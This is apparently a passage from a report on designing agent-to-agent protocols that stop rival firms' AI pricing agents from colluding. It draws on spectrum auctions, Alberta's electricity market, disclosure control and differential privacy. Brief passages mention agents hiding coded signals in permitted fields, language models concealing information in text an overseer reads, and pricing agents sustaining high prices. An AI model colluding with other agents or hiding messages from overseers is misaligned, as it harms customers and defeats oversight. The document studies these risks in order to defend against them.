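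### Building the rules into the protocol

To apply these rules, software needs the market role of each party to a conversation, such as seller of parcel delivery in one city. Each party could declare its role through an A2A extension of the kind described earlier. The role should belong to the company, and an outside registry should check it. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) warn in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that developers can copy, modify or restart agents with almost no effort to escape sanctions. A role attached only to an agent would be just as easy to change.

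Each pair of roles would then have its own schema. The schema for a buyer and a seller would include prices, quantities, addresses and collection dates. The schema for two sellers in the same market would contain almost nothing except the fields for a subcontract. A gateway between the firms would process each message in this order:

1. It looks up both companies' roles and selects the schema. If a role is missing, it rejects the message.
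2. It rejects the message if it contains any field that the schema does not list.
3. It checks the values, for example that a quote is open for acceptance now and that the collection date is close enough.
4. It delivers the message, or returns an error that names the rule.

If A's agent sent B a planned price of €6, the gateway would reject the message because both firms sell in the same market and the allowed message types have no field for planned prices. The gateway would not need to judge A's intent. Rejecting unlisted fields by default matters because a list of banned fields would miss any new field the firms invented.

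*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gateway, built to protect a personal assistant from manipulative outside agents. A language model turns each incoming message into fields such as room type and price per night. Ordinary software then checks every field against a closed list of names, types and permitted values, and replaces free strings such as hotel names with identifiers like "hotel_1". The list has no field for a general message. The gateway and a second filter, which limited the personal data the assistant could reveal, together cut the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 84 to 10 per cent and of security attacks from 60 to 3 per cent. The assistant did its work about as well as before, or better.

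These results show that strict fields can leave enough room for useful work, but they are weaker evidence about collusion. The assistant's owner wants the filter to work, whereas two colluding firms would both want it to fail, so neither firm must be able to control the gateway. The gateway should also require agents to fill in the fields themselves, since they could exploit the mistakes of a language model that interprets their prose. Even then, agents could send coded messages through permitted prices or dates.

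The gateway's operator would see every live quote in the market, so a company owned by the delivery firms, as ATP was by the airlines, would be a poor choice. The gateway can keep the official channel from carrying the proposal, but it cannot stop A from phoning B or connecting to B's agent directly.

### What negotiation loses without free text

Fixed fields limit negotiators, who use words to explain offers and settle unusual requests. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller over quantity and payment, in which only the buyer knew what demand would be. The agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of cases.

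Limiting the agents to numerical offers raised the buyer's share of the gain from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent when both sides used GPT-5-mini, but the restriction favoured sellers with Google's mid-tier and flagship models. A rule that looks neutral could therefore help or hurt the retailer, depending on which models the two sides use.

Removing the text also removes some deception. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had buyer and seller agents submit a price and a written message in each round. In one negotiation, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. They had another model rate honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for full openness even against the agent's own interest. When only one side knew both parties' limits, it averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 with all five models tested, close to the level for misleading but technically true statements.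 Training a small model to maximise its own gain made it bargain better but less honestly.

A protocol can allow free text between a buyer and a seller, where the case for it is strongest, and exclude it between rivals, where the danger of collusion is greatest. The retailer could then use text to ask A to avoid a school entrance at 8.30, but A's agent could not use it to contact B's. Harrington and colleagues' laboratory markets support this division, since free text helped sellers coordinate more than price announcements did.

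### Subcontracts, joint buying and forwarded quotes

The division is harder to maintain when rivals also work for each other. The airline settlement allowed airlines to communicate where "reasonably necessary" to set a joint fare, and a delivery protocol needs a similar exception. If A's vans break down and it wants B to carry 200 parcels, the gateway could open a subcontract schema once A provides the reference number of an order it has already won. The schema would have fields for the number of parcels, addresses, collection time and B's fee, but not for the price the retailer pays A. It would close when B finished the job.

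B would still learn that A was short of vans, and A would learn that B had some to spare. The firms could also use a subcontract to share the profits of collusion. If A won the order at €6 and paid B €5 a parcel to carry 200 of them, B would earn €200 above its normal return, perhaps as a reward for quoting too high to win. Telling the retailer who is carrying its parcels would at least let it ask why a losing bidder has the work. An unusual job may need details that don't fit the fields, so the protocol should let the firms refer it to staff so the agents don't have to work around the form.

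Joint buying shows why each role must be tied to a particular market. Suppose a second retailer sends 300 parcels a week and the two combine their orders to get a better price. Both buy delivery, but they may also compete to sell shoes. Each retailer's parcel count reveals roughly how much it sells, and a forecast of extra parcels could reveal a planned sale. A purchasing agent could collect the orders separately and show the combined 1,200 parcels only to the delivery firms. If it also gave the total to the retailers, each could subtract its own parcels to find the other's.

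A buyer may also pass one seller's quote to another, and banning this would take away a common bargaining tool. The retailer should be able to tell B that it has an offer of €4.20, but B should have no way to ask A whether this is true. In *Gypsum*, the Supreme Court rejected the plasterboard makers' justification for checking competitors' quotes with them in this way.

The retailer's freedom to bluff also protects competition. If B cannot tell whether the €4.20 is real, it has only weak evidence that A has broken a collusive agreement. A digital signature that anyone could check would turn the forwarded quote into proof of A's price cut. Cryptographers have designed signatures that convince only the intended recipient, which would let the retailer rely on A's quote without being able to prove it to B. But B may then not believe the retailer when the offer is genuine.

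## Signals hidden inside permitted messages

The gateway would reject a message in which A tells B that it plans to charge €6. But A could hide a similar proposal in a message the gateway accepts. Suppose A publishes a list price of €6.200415 per parcel, at which any small shop can order. The shop effectively pays €6.20, since the last four digits add less than a cent. But if A and B have agreed on a code, B might read "04" as customer number 4 and "15" as the date from which it should stop quoting to that customer. A hidden signal like this is a meaning that sender and receiver attach to a permitted message without others seeing it, and any choice that a protocol leaves to the sender can carry one.

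### Measuring the room for signals

A sender that can choose freely among n options can convey at most log₂ n bits per message, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Four freely chosen digits have 10,000 possible values and can carry log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. A menu of nine permitted price steps can carry about 3.2 bits. These are upper limits, which a sender reaches only if it is equally willing to choose every option, and it will rarely choose one that loses an order just to send a hidden signal.

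One choice from a menu of nine carries only 3.2 bits, which is too little for a sentence but can be enough for colluding firms. Saying which of three firms should win next week's order takes 1.6 bits, and accepting or refusing takes one. To propose a price rise, A might pick one of 16 price levels and one of four starting Mondays, which makes 64 combinations, or six bits. Two choices from the menu are enough for this, since they offer 81 combinations. A single choice each week adds up to about 165 bits over a year. Repetition also lets firms correct misunderstandings, since A can see from B's next quote whether B understood.

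### Market numbers in US spectrum bids

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning radio licences in 1994. It sold many licences at once, in rounds in which companies could raise the bid on any licence they were eligible for. The auction ended when a round passed without new bids. After every round, the FCC published each bid with the bidder's name. Bids were in whole dollars and often ran into the millions, so changing the last three digits cost almost nothing.

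In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton and Schwartz (1999) studied an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and offered 1,479 licences in 493 numbered markets. Three digits that a bidder can choose freely carry 10.0 bits, which is enough to identify any one of the 493 markets, since that takes 8.9 bits.

Two of the bidders, USWest and McLeod, wanted Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59 USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid of $287,000 since round 24. McLeod could see from the last three digits that the bid was about Rochester. It took Waterloo back for $345,000, or $58,000 more than before, and then bid for Rochester again. In round 64 USWest raised its bid for Rochester and bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another Iowa licence that McLeod was winning. McLeod recovered Marshalltown but stopped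 bidding for Rochester, which USWest won for $1,059,000.

Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids and found 37 episodes of retaliation, though they stress that their evidence is circumstantial. Bidders used market numbers as a code in 23 episodes and won the licence they wanted in 12. The other 14 episodes involved no code, and retaliation worked in seven. In one of those seven, NorthCoast was competing with NextWave for Canton, Ohio, when it bid for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had been winning for about a hundred rounds. NextWave paid more to recover Harrisburg and gave up Canton. The code made threats clearer, but the similar success rates suggest that retaliation could work without it.

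The effect on prices is harder to establish. Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40 per cent of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On licences open to companies of any size, they paid $2.52 per person covered, while the others paid $4.34, or $3.58 excluding Sprint, which paid unusually high prices. On licences reserved for small companies, where competition was stronger, the two groups paid about the same on average. Yet Cramton and Schwartz estimated that signalling reduced the prices of the licences won through it by no more than $17.5 million in total, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. They suspect that the threat of retaliation lowered prices more widely, including on licences where nobody retaliated. That is plausible, but the six may also have been better at finding cheap licences.

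### Preset bids and hidden names

The FCC replaced typed bids with a menu of amounts, so a bidder could no longer write a market number into its price. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, report that auctions in 2000 and 2006 offered nine amounts for each licence, starting at the minimum acceptable bid and rising in steps of roughly 10 per cent.

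A bidder restricted to a menu of bid amounts could still retaliate through its choice of licence. In the 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for a licence in Hawaii. T-Mobile immediately bid for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had been winning for more than 50 rounds and T-Mobile had never bid before. Cavalier took Columbia back and never bid for Hawaii again. The menu limited the information in a bid's amount to 3.2 bits, but choosing one of the auction's 1,122 licences could convey another 10.1 bits, about as much as three freely chosen digits.

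In 2008 the FCC also hid the bidders' names until the auction was over, and published only the highest bid for each licence after each round. For most licences it offered only one bid amount in each round, so bidders could not signal through the price. By the strictest of several definitions, Bajari and Yeo found 38 episodes of retaliation in 2006 and 17 in 2008, although companies made more than twice as many bids in 2008. They caution that the licences, the bidders and the state of the industry also differed. Some of the 17 episodes were probably coincidences, because bidders in 2008 could not see whom they were outbidding, and some of the 38 may have been coincidences too.

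Bajari and Yeo also found that bids well above the minimum fell from 4.3 per cent of bids in an early auction, where companies typed in amounts, to about 1 per cent in the two auctions that used a menu of nine choices. The menu itself rules out some of these bids, so the fall is weak evidence that companies stopped coordinating.

Hiding names deprived honest bidders of useful information. MetroPCS and others argued that small companies needed to know who else was bidding, because the interest of established companies reassured lenders that a licence was worth its price.

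### Recognisable offers in Alberta

Removing names does not always make data anonymous. In Alberta's wholesale electricity market, producers state how much power they will supply each hour and at what price, up to $999.99 per megawatt-hour. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand. Until 2017, it published all offers, without names, about ten minutes after each hour. Producers could revise their offers until two hours before delivery, so what they read about the hour ending at 6 a.m. could influence their prices from 9 a.m. The operator published the names 60 days later, which let producers check their guesses about who had made each offer.

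The consultancy CRA (2011) warned the province's market monitor that the hourly report could make coordination easier. In 2013 the monitor alleged that producers were "tagging" their offers with patterns that revealed who they were, but it did not publish the patterns. Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, later identified two of them.

TransCanada's offer prices followed a pattern in the cents. On the first of the month they ended in 6, 15, 24, 33, 42, 51 or 60 cents. The endings rose by one cent a day until the fourth and by ten cents a day until the seventh, and the cycle restarted on the eighth. The pattern fitted 86.5 per cent of TransCanada's offers above $100. A large rival that attributed every matching offer to TransCanada would have been right 82 to 87 per cent of the time. Two digits can carry 6.6 bits, and only 2.3 are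 needed to distinguish five large producers. TransCanada dropped the pattern in August 2013, the month the monitor published its allegations. That timing looks suspicious, though a producer might also mark its offers so that its own traders can find them in the report.

Capital Power sometimes made at least four offers exactly one dollar apart. One afternoon in February 2013, it had a series of such offers from $936 to $942, nearly all for power it had first offered at less than $30. Its prices were generally higher when it used this pattern. But most large rivals that relied on the pattern would have identified Capital Power correctly only about a third of the time, because ATCO, another producer, often made similar offers.

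A producer can also reveal its identity unintentionally. Capital Power made 92 per cent of the high-priced offers for exactly 51 megawatt-hours, perhaps just because of the size of its plants.

Producers seemed to react to the report. When rivals made large changes to their high-priced offers, ATCO was 2.5 percentage points more likely to change its own four hours later, and Capital Power was 2.2 points more likely. Four hours is the shortest delay at which a producer could have used the report. On average, the two companies changed their offers 12.1 and 6.2 per cent of the time, respectively. But Brown and colleagues found that when Capital Power had used its pattern, TransCanada's newly raised offers were about $30 lower than otherwise, which looks more like undercutting than cooperation.

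Software can find patterns that people miss. Brown, Cajueiro and colleagues (2023), in *Information and Transparency*, trained programs on named offers at least 60 days old, then had them identify the producers behind new, anonymous offers. Before the monitor's 2013 report, the programs were right 86 per cent of the time on average. Producers then began to vary their prices more randomly, and accuracy fell below 50 per cent in some cases, but the programs eventually learned to identify them again. A pricing agent could also learn to identify its competitors, so a protocol designer should test anonymous data by trying to identify the firms in it.

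### The end of the hourly report

*Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*, by Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas, gives the most direct estimate of the report's effect on prices. The paper recalculates prices for all 52,584 hours from 2010 to 2015, leaving out the price changes that producers made after the last report they could use. Actual prices were 4.2 per cent higher on average than the recalculated ones, which added about $1.14 billion to the value of the electricity consumed. They were higher in only 14 per cent of hours, lower in 23 per cent and the same in the rest, but the increases were much larger than the decreases. On one morning in September 2011, the price was $849, compared with an estimated $295 without the changes.

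Two of the three researchers worked for the market monitor, which had asked for the report to end. Their method also assumes that producers would have made the same first offers if they had known they could not revise them. And the estimate does not separate collusion from each producer using the data to exploit its own market power.

Alberta's utilities regulator accepted in May 2017 that the report had helped producers raise prices under some conditions. It also found that producers could use the data to signal to each other, but it did not find that they had done so in any specific instance. It ordered the operator to stop publishing the report. The monitor had earlier proposed the milder remedy of grouping the offers into price bands.

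Honest producers seem to have lost little. *Wholesale Price Prediction* (Brown, Eckert and Silveira, 2025) found that the report improved their price forecasts under certain conditions, but that the economic benefit was minimal. *Evaluating the Role of Information Disclosure on Bidding Behavior* (Brown, Cajueiro and colleagues, 2024) found that data about the whole market predicted producers' bids well and that details about individual firms added little.

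### Removing choices that honest firms do not need

A designer can check each field in a message and ask which choices the sender needs for legitimate business. The table applies this check to some messages the delivery firms might send.

| Choice left to the sender | Capacity | Design answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits below the cent in a list price | 13.3 bits | Round to the cent |
| One of nine price steps | 3.2 bits | Offer fewer steps |
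| Order of 200 addresses in a subcontract | About 1,245 bits | Sort them by a fixed rule |
| Message identifier of 32 hexadecimal characters | 128 bits | Let the gateway assign it |
| Second of the hour at which a message arrives | 11.8 bits | Deliver messages in hourly batches |

The price fields are among the smaller channels. When A asks B to carry 200 parcels, the order of the addresses could hide about 155 characters of text. The gateway can prevent this, without burdening honest firms, by allowing only one valid encoding for each meaning. It sorts the addresses, puts the fields in a fixed order and always writes prices with two decimals, so that a sender cannot use "4.2" and "4.20" to signal different things.

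Inspecting identifiers does not expose hidden messages, because a proper identifier is often a random string and an encrypted message looks random too. If the gateway generates the identifier itself, the sender can't use it to encode a message.

Batching removes signals in the timing of messages but delays every message. An hour's delay doesn't matter for a weekly quote, but it might matter to a firm whose vans have just broken down. B can also still see whether A sent anything, which can convey one bit.

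Coarser prices can weaken competition. If the delivery firms had to quote in ten-cent steps between €4 and €7, each quote could take 31 values and carry at most about 5.0 bits. But if all three quoted €4.10, none would gain by dropping to €4, where it would earn nothing above its normal return, so the retailer could pay €90 a week more than under full competition. Cheating on a collusive price would also be slightly less tempting. A firm undercutting a price of €6 would have to quote €5.90 and would earn €1,710, instead of the €1,791 it could earn at €5.99.

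Rounding only the prices that rivals can see is therefore better. The retailer would receive A's exact quote, and the hub would round the Monday index. Without rounding, even an average can pass on a signal. If B and C quoted whole euros, they could work out the last digits of A's quote from an index with enough decimals.

Rounding prices to whole dollars would have solved only part of the problem in the Alberta case. It would have removed the cents from TransCanada's prices, but left Capital Power's one-dollar steps and the size of its offers visible. Free text is even harder to control, since, as Idowu and colleagues point out, language models can hide information in ordinary text that an overseer reads without noticing it.

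### Collusion-free protocols in cryptography

Cryptographers have tried to remove hidden signals completely. An ordinary secure protocol lets several parties calculate a joint result, such as the lowest of three quotes, without showing each other their inputs. It usually requires each party to choose random numbers, but a dishonest party can choose numbers that encode a message. The protocol still gives the correct result and keeps every input private.

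In *Collusion-Free Protocols*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) set a stricter standard, under which the parties can communicate no more during the protocol than if each had handed their input to a trusted person and received only the result. The central idea is to leave each party only one valid message at each step, apart from the choices that belong to the task itself. They proved that such protocols exist for every finite task in which the parties' actions are public. The proof relies on standard cryptography and on physical sealed envelopes, which software agents do not have.

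Alwen, shelat and Visconti (2008) replaced the envelopes with a mediator in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*. All messages pass through the mediator, which adds its own randomness, so patterns the sender hides do not reach the receiver. Their constructions covered two basic cryptographic tasks, and later work extended the approach to any joint calculation. If the mediator is dishonest, the parties can collude again, but their inputs stay private and the result stays correct. That privacy would be an advantage over the delivery firms' gateway, whose operator sees every live quote.

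Neither version stops the parties from agreeing on a code beforehand or talking over another connection. The guarantee also does not restrict choices that are part of the task. If the task is to publish a price that each firm sets freely, a firm can still signal with the price.

### What a schema can guarantee

A designer can count the options in every field of a message that passes through the gateway, and use that count to calculate the most information a sender could hide in those fields. This limit holds however capable the agents are, because it does not depend on recognising their codes. An inspector who looks for suspicious patterns has no such guarantee, and in Alberta the patterns went on for years.

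The ceiling cannot be zero as long as firms set their own prices and rivals can see them. If A raises its list price from €5 to €6 and keeps it there, B can read the increase as a proposal, just as airlines read each other's fares and footnote codes. A schema can require A to sell at €6, which may lose it customers and so makes the signal more expensive than one sent in four spare digits. But the schema cannot distinguish an invitation to collude from an honest response to higher fuel costs. Agents don't need a code either, since the pricing agents in the experiments kept prices high by watching prices alone. Further protection requires changing how much firms can see of each other's prices.

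## Combining data from several firms

A hub can limit what rivals see of each other's prices by aggregating them, that is, publishing a combined figure such as an average instead of each firm's price. The Monday index already does this. How well the index hides A's price depends on how many firms contribute, how large they are and what the reader already knows.

### Working back from an average

Suppose A, B and C also deliver bulky goods such as washing machines, for which they charge €10, €12 and €11. If the hub gives each firm equal weight, the average is €11, and a customer cannot tell from it what any one firm charges. But B and C can work out A's price exactly if they pool their figures. The three prices must add up to 3 × €11 = €33, and subtracting €12 and €11 leaves €10. Any two of the firms can do the same to the third. B alone can work out that A and C charge €10.50 on average,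 which is within 50 cents of both prices.

Now suppose the hub weights prices by volume, and A makes 70 per cent of the deliveries, B 20 per cent and C 10 per cent. The index is 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.1 × 11 = €10.50. B knows its own price and share, so it can remove its contribution:

(10.50 − 0.2 × 12) / 0.8 = 10.125.

B's estimate of A's price, made without C's help, is only 12.5 cents too high. Rounding the index to the nearest ten cents would barely matter, since B could still place its estimate between €10.06 and €10.19.

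B's error is C's share of the remaining volume (0.1/0.8) multiplied by the gap between C's price and A's (€1). A firm can therefore estimate its largest rival's price closely from an average when that rival is much larger than the others, or when rivals charge similar prices. Firms that sell an identical service usually charge similar prices, and if they are colluding on a single price, the average is that price.

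### Rules from official statistics

Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish business figures, because an entry in a table of turnover by industry and region may cover only one or two companies. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025), a guide for these offices, assumes that a company's figure is most likely to be worked out by its competitors, who know the industry and can subtract their own numbers from the published total.

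The simplest safeguard is a minimum number of contributors, usually three. With only two, each firm can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) reports that Japan's competition authority did not let firms in the titanium sponge industry exchange even aggregate data, because there were only two of them.

Three contributors are enough only if no two of them pool their figures. If two might, the minimum has to be four. A financial adviser who works for several contributors can pool their figures without the contributors ever meeting. A software company that runs the pricing agents of both B and C would be in the same position, so a hub should count independent holders of data rather than companies. According to the handbook, there is little point in a minimum above three, because an office can rarely know how many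 contributors might pool their data. That advice suits a statistical office better than a hub for rival sellers, where pooling is the main danger.

Other rules concern size. A dominance rule treats a figure as unsafe if the n largest contributors account for more than k per cent of the total. *Producing Safe Tables*, a guide to software for protecting such tables, describes n = 3 and k = 70 as a common choice. Under the p% rule, a figure is unsafe if the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest one's figure to within p per cent. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the figure is unsafe when

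X − x₂ − x₁ < (p/100) × x₁.

The table applies these rules to the volumes of bulky deliveries.

| Rule | Requirement | Shares of 70%, 20% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | At least 3 contributors | Pass |
| Largest share | No more than 70% | Pass |
| Dominance, n = 3 and k = 70 | Three largest have no more than 70% | Fail |
| p% rule, p = 10 | B's estimate of A's volume is at least 10% too high | Pass, at 14% |

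The dominance rule would block every index with three contributors, since the three largest always make up the whole index. A limit on the largest share alone, which both the 1996 safety zone and the Agri Stats settlement use, can permit too much disclosure. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* gives the example of a total of 100,000 to which two companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000. The largest company has only half the total, but by subtracting its own figure from the total, the second company can estimate the largest company's figure at 51,000, which is 2 per cent too high. If A, B and C had shares of 49, 49 and 2 per cent, their index would satisfy a minimum of three firms and a limit of 70 per cent on the largest share, yet B could estimate A's price with an error of only 4 per cent of the gap between A's price and C's.

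The p% rule, which the handbook recommends, covers this case, but it was designed for totals such as turnover. In the table, B overestimates A's volume by 14 per cent, so the figure passes, but B can use the same index to estimate A's price to within 1.25 per cent. A hub that publishes prices should therefore run the test on prices, by removing each contributor's figure in turn and checking how close the result comes to any rival's price.

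The handbook also tells offices to keep the value of p secret, because someone who knows p can rule out any values that would have made a published figure fail the test. This advice would be hard to follow in a protocol, because firms and competition authorities need to know the rules in advance.

### Subtracting one answer from another

Figures that are each safe to publish alone can reveal a sensitive figure when published together. In one of the handbook's examples, a sector produces €56,600 million, and two of its three parts produce €47,600 million and €8,002 million. The office withholds the sensitive figure for the third part, but anyone can subtract to get €998 million. To prevent this, the office has to withhold the figure for another part too, which statisticians call secondary suppression, or not publish the total.

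A hub that answers custom queries creates many such pairs. Suppose a fourth firm, D, joins the index for bulky goods and charges €13. One query returns the average for all four firms, which is €11.50. Another returns the average for firms with electric vans (B, C and D), which is €12. Each answer covers at least three firms, but 4 × 11.50 − 3 × 12 = 10, which is A's price. Joining the index can also expose a firm's price. If the first three firms keep their prices unchanged when D joins, the rise in the average from €11 to €11.50 reveals D's price.

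An agent can search for these combinations automatically with very little computation, whereas a person might not bother. If the hub offers ten yes-or-no filters, each of which can be set to yes, no or ignore, there are 59,049 possible queries. Tools of this kind already exist for people. According to the complaint in the Federal Register, Agri Stats had an online system called Dataminer, which pork processors could query to compare their prices with the national average.

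An agent might also work out which firms are in an unnamed group, much as software identified the producers behind anonymous offers in Alberta. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found that AI agents could identify people by combining weak clues with other data, and that safeguards against this could make the agents worse at legitimate tasks.

The safest option is for the hub to publish a fixed set of averages for fixed groups and refuse custom queries. A retailer that wants the average price of weekend delivery may then find that no group matches. Checking each query against earlier ones would allow more choice, but the hub would have to consider every combination of answers, including answers that different agents could share with each other.

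### Adding noise

Differential privacy protects a contributor without any assumption about what the reader already knows. The hub adds random noise to a result so that it would be almost as likely whatever figure any one firm had supplied. Let M be the hub's procedure, and let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one firm's figure. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

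Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

*Formally Private Definitions, Fundamental Mechanisms, and Algorithms* credits this definition to Dwork, McSherry and others in 2006. A smaller privacy parameter, ε, means stronger protection. At ε = 1, any result is at most about 2.7 times as likely under one figure as under the other. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to have kept to an agreed price of €12 or secretly charged €10. After seeing one noisy index, B can be at most 73 per cent sure that A cheated, even if B knows C's price exactly.

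Noise for an average usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. The distribution's scale, which is also the average size of the error, equals the most that one firm could change the result, divided by ε. If prices lie between €5 and €15, one of n firms can change the average by at most €10/n, so the scale is €10/(nε).

| Firms in the average | Noise scale at ε = 1 | Chance that the index is wrong by more than €0.50 |
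|---|---|---|
| 3 | €3.33 | 86% |
| 5 | €2.00 | 78% |
| 50 | €0.20 | 8% |
| 500 | €0.02 | Almost zero |

The hub can give a strong guarantee and still publish an accurate average when 500 firms contribute, but with only five, the noise is larger than most of the differences that customers care about. Strong guarantees therefore reduce accuracy most in concentrated markets, where collusion is most likely. For the original parcel index, with three firms and quotes between €4 and €7, the noise scale at ε = 1 would be €1, so the retailer could no longer use the index to judge whether a quote of €4.60 was high. Reducing the scale to five cents would require ε = 20, which provides no meaningful protection because one result could be 485 million times as likely under one quote as under another.

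Differential privacy also doesn't hide what all firms have in common. If 500 firms raise their prices from €10 to €12, the index will show the increase to within a few cents. The noise weakens a cartel by making it harder to catch one firm cutting its price, but the index can still give the firms a common target.

Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy, according to NIST, the US standards institute. In March 2025, NIST published guidelines to help organisations assess software vendors' claims about it. A hub's claim to offer "differential privacy" guarantees very little unless the hub also states ε and how often it will publish.

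Noise also affects whether firms will contribute. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (Liu and Rahimian, 2026) models competing suppliers that each have a private forecast of demand. Noise reduces how much a supplier's report helps its rivals, but it also makes the shared forecast less accurate. Two similar suppliers won't share at any noise level unless the platform adds information of its own. Where noise does lead suppliers to share, the platform should add no more than that requires. The model doesn't include collusion, so it measures only the harm noise does to honest firms.

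### Weekly releases and repeated questions

The guarantee weakens each time the hub publishes. Under the simplest accounting rule, the values of ε add up. If A charges €10 for four weeks and the hub publishes four indexes at ε = 1, the total is 4, and B could be up to 98 per cent sure that A cheated. After a year of weekly releases, the total would be 52.

The hub could fix the total for the year at 1 and give each release 1/52 of it. The noise scale would rise to €104 with five firms and €1.04 with 500, so even the large market would lose much of the benefit. More precise methods of calculating the total allow less noise. With Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, the scale grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases, or about sevenfold over a year instead of 52-fold. That helps a market with hundreds of firms far more than one with five.

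Agents add a further problem if the hub draws new noise for every query, because they can repeat a question and average the answers. With five firms and ε = 1, a single answer has a standard deviation of €2.83, but the average of 400 answers has a standard deviation of 14 cents. The hub can prevent this by calculating one noisy index each Monday and giving everyone the stored figure. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) compared the two approaches. After one extra query, an attacker's estimates were wrong by an average of 16.5 per cent when the system drew fresh noise and 22.4 per cent when it repeated a stored answer. Further queries continued to help the attacker only with fresh noise.

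The choice of statistics matters as well as their number. *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates* (Zhang, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeating an average over the same contributors only makes that average more precise. To isolate one contributor, an observer needs averages over groups that include it and groups that leave it out. Different statistics about an unchanged group are also risky, because together they can reveal the list of values, though not who supplied which. For example, if the hub added no noise, the averages of three delivery firms' prices, squared prices and cubed prices would be enough to recover all three prices. A firm that recognised its own price would then only have to work out which of the other two prices belonged to which rival.

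### Averages without a trusted hub

In all these arrangements the hub sees every firm's price. It could leak them, lose them to a hacker or help the firms collude. Each firm could instead add noise to its price before sending it. This removes the need to trust the hub but makes the average much less accurate. At the same ε, the typical error is more than twice as large with five firms and 22 times as large with 500.

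Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method for calculating a joint result from private inputs, avoids that loss. In a simple version for the bulky-goods prices, each firm splits its price into three numbers between 0 and 99, called shares, and sends one to each of three independent operators. The firm picks two shares at random and chooses the third so that the last two digits of the sum are its price. For example, A's price is €10, so if it draws 37 and 81, its third share is 92, which brings the sum to 210.

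| | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's shares | 37 | 81 | 92 | 10 |
| B's shares | 54 | 23 | 35 | 12 |
| C's shares | 68 | 95 | 48 | 11 |
| Last two digits of each operator's total | 59 | 99 | 75 | 33 |

Each operator adds the shares it receives and announces the last two digits of its total. The announced numbers add up to 233, which ends in 33, so the average price is €11. Even two operators together would see only random numbers, so all three would have to conspire to learn A's price. If the firms exchanged shares directly, they could hide signals in the random numbers.

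The method keeps the inputs private, but the result can still reveal them. B and C can recover A's price by subtracting their own prices from the exact total, so the index needs the same minimum counts or noise as before. The operators can add the noise jointly. The calculation also does not verify that C entered its real price, and no one holds a full set of prices that an authority could later inspect. Firms that want to collude can use the same method to calculate a total in private.

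### Cartels that preferred less detail

In the 1990s, a cartel of firms that made isostatic graphite, a material for electrodes and semiconductors, met in Italy to divide up customers. They passed round a pocket calculator, and each firm secretly added its own sales. They all saw the final total, so each firm could work out its own market share but not its rivals'.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) collect several cases like this in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*. Makers of copper plumbing tubes ran a European cartel from 1988 to 2001. At first they gave their sales figures to one person, who compiled a spreadsheet, but from 1998 they reported to a statistical bureau that returned only totals. Four plasterboard producers sent their figures to a consultant, who also returned only the total. These firms were already breaking the law, so a wish to comply with it cannot easily explain why they chose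 to receive only totals.

The cases are evidence against the idea that less detailed data makes collusion harder. Sugaya and Wolitzky distinguish three effects of better information in a cartel. It helps the firms detect cheating and choose the most profitable price for current conditions, but it also shows each firm when and how to cheat most profitably.

This last effect can dominate when firms divide the market. Suppose A, B and C each agree to serve one city and stay out of the others. A charges €6 a parcel when demand is strong and €5 when it is weak, and delivers 600 parcels a week either way. C, whose cost is €4 a parcel, is considering undercutting A for one week. If C does not know whether demand in A's city is strong, it can quote just under €5 and win for certain, or quote just under €6 and win half the time. Either plan earns about €600 on average. If C can use last week's detailed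 data to see whether demand there is strong, it can wait for a strong week and earn almost €1,200. The detailed data doubles the reward for cheating, and A does not need it to detect the cheating, because A would notice a rival in its own city.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a more general version of this result. If each firm can always detect entry into its home market, and needs no information about other markets to set its own price, then more precise data about rivals never makes the arrangement easier to sustain and can make it harder. In one of their examples, ten firms operate in ten markets, and demand in each market switches between two levels. If demand has a 90 per cent chance of staying the same each period, their formulas imply that the best deviation earns about 21 per cent more when firms see all prices and sales than when they see only the industry total. This raises the minimum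 discount factor for collusion from about 0.79 to 0.82.

When firms cannot always detect entry, data with an intermediate level of detail helps a cartel most, because very coarse data hides cheating and very fine data makes cheating more profitable. But in other work, the same economists find that full transparency is best for a cartel in some standard models with linear demand.

The historical evidence is suggestive but limited. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on combined data also divided markets or customers, compared with 10 of 20 others, but the difference is not statistically significant. Firms may also have preferred totals simply because they were reluctant to show rivals their own figures, as Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge.

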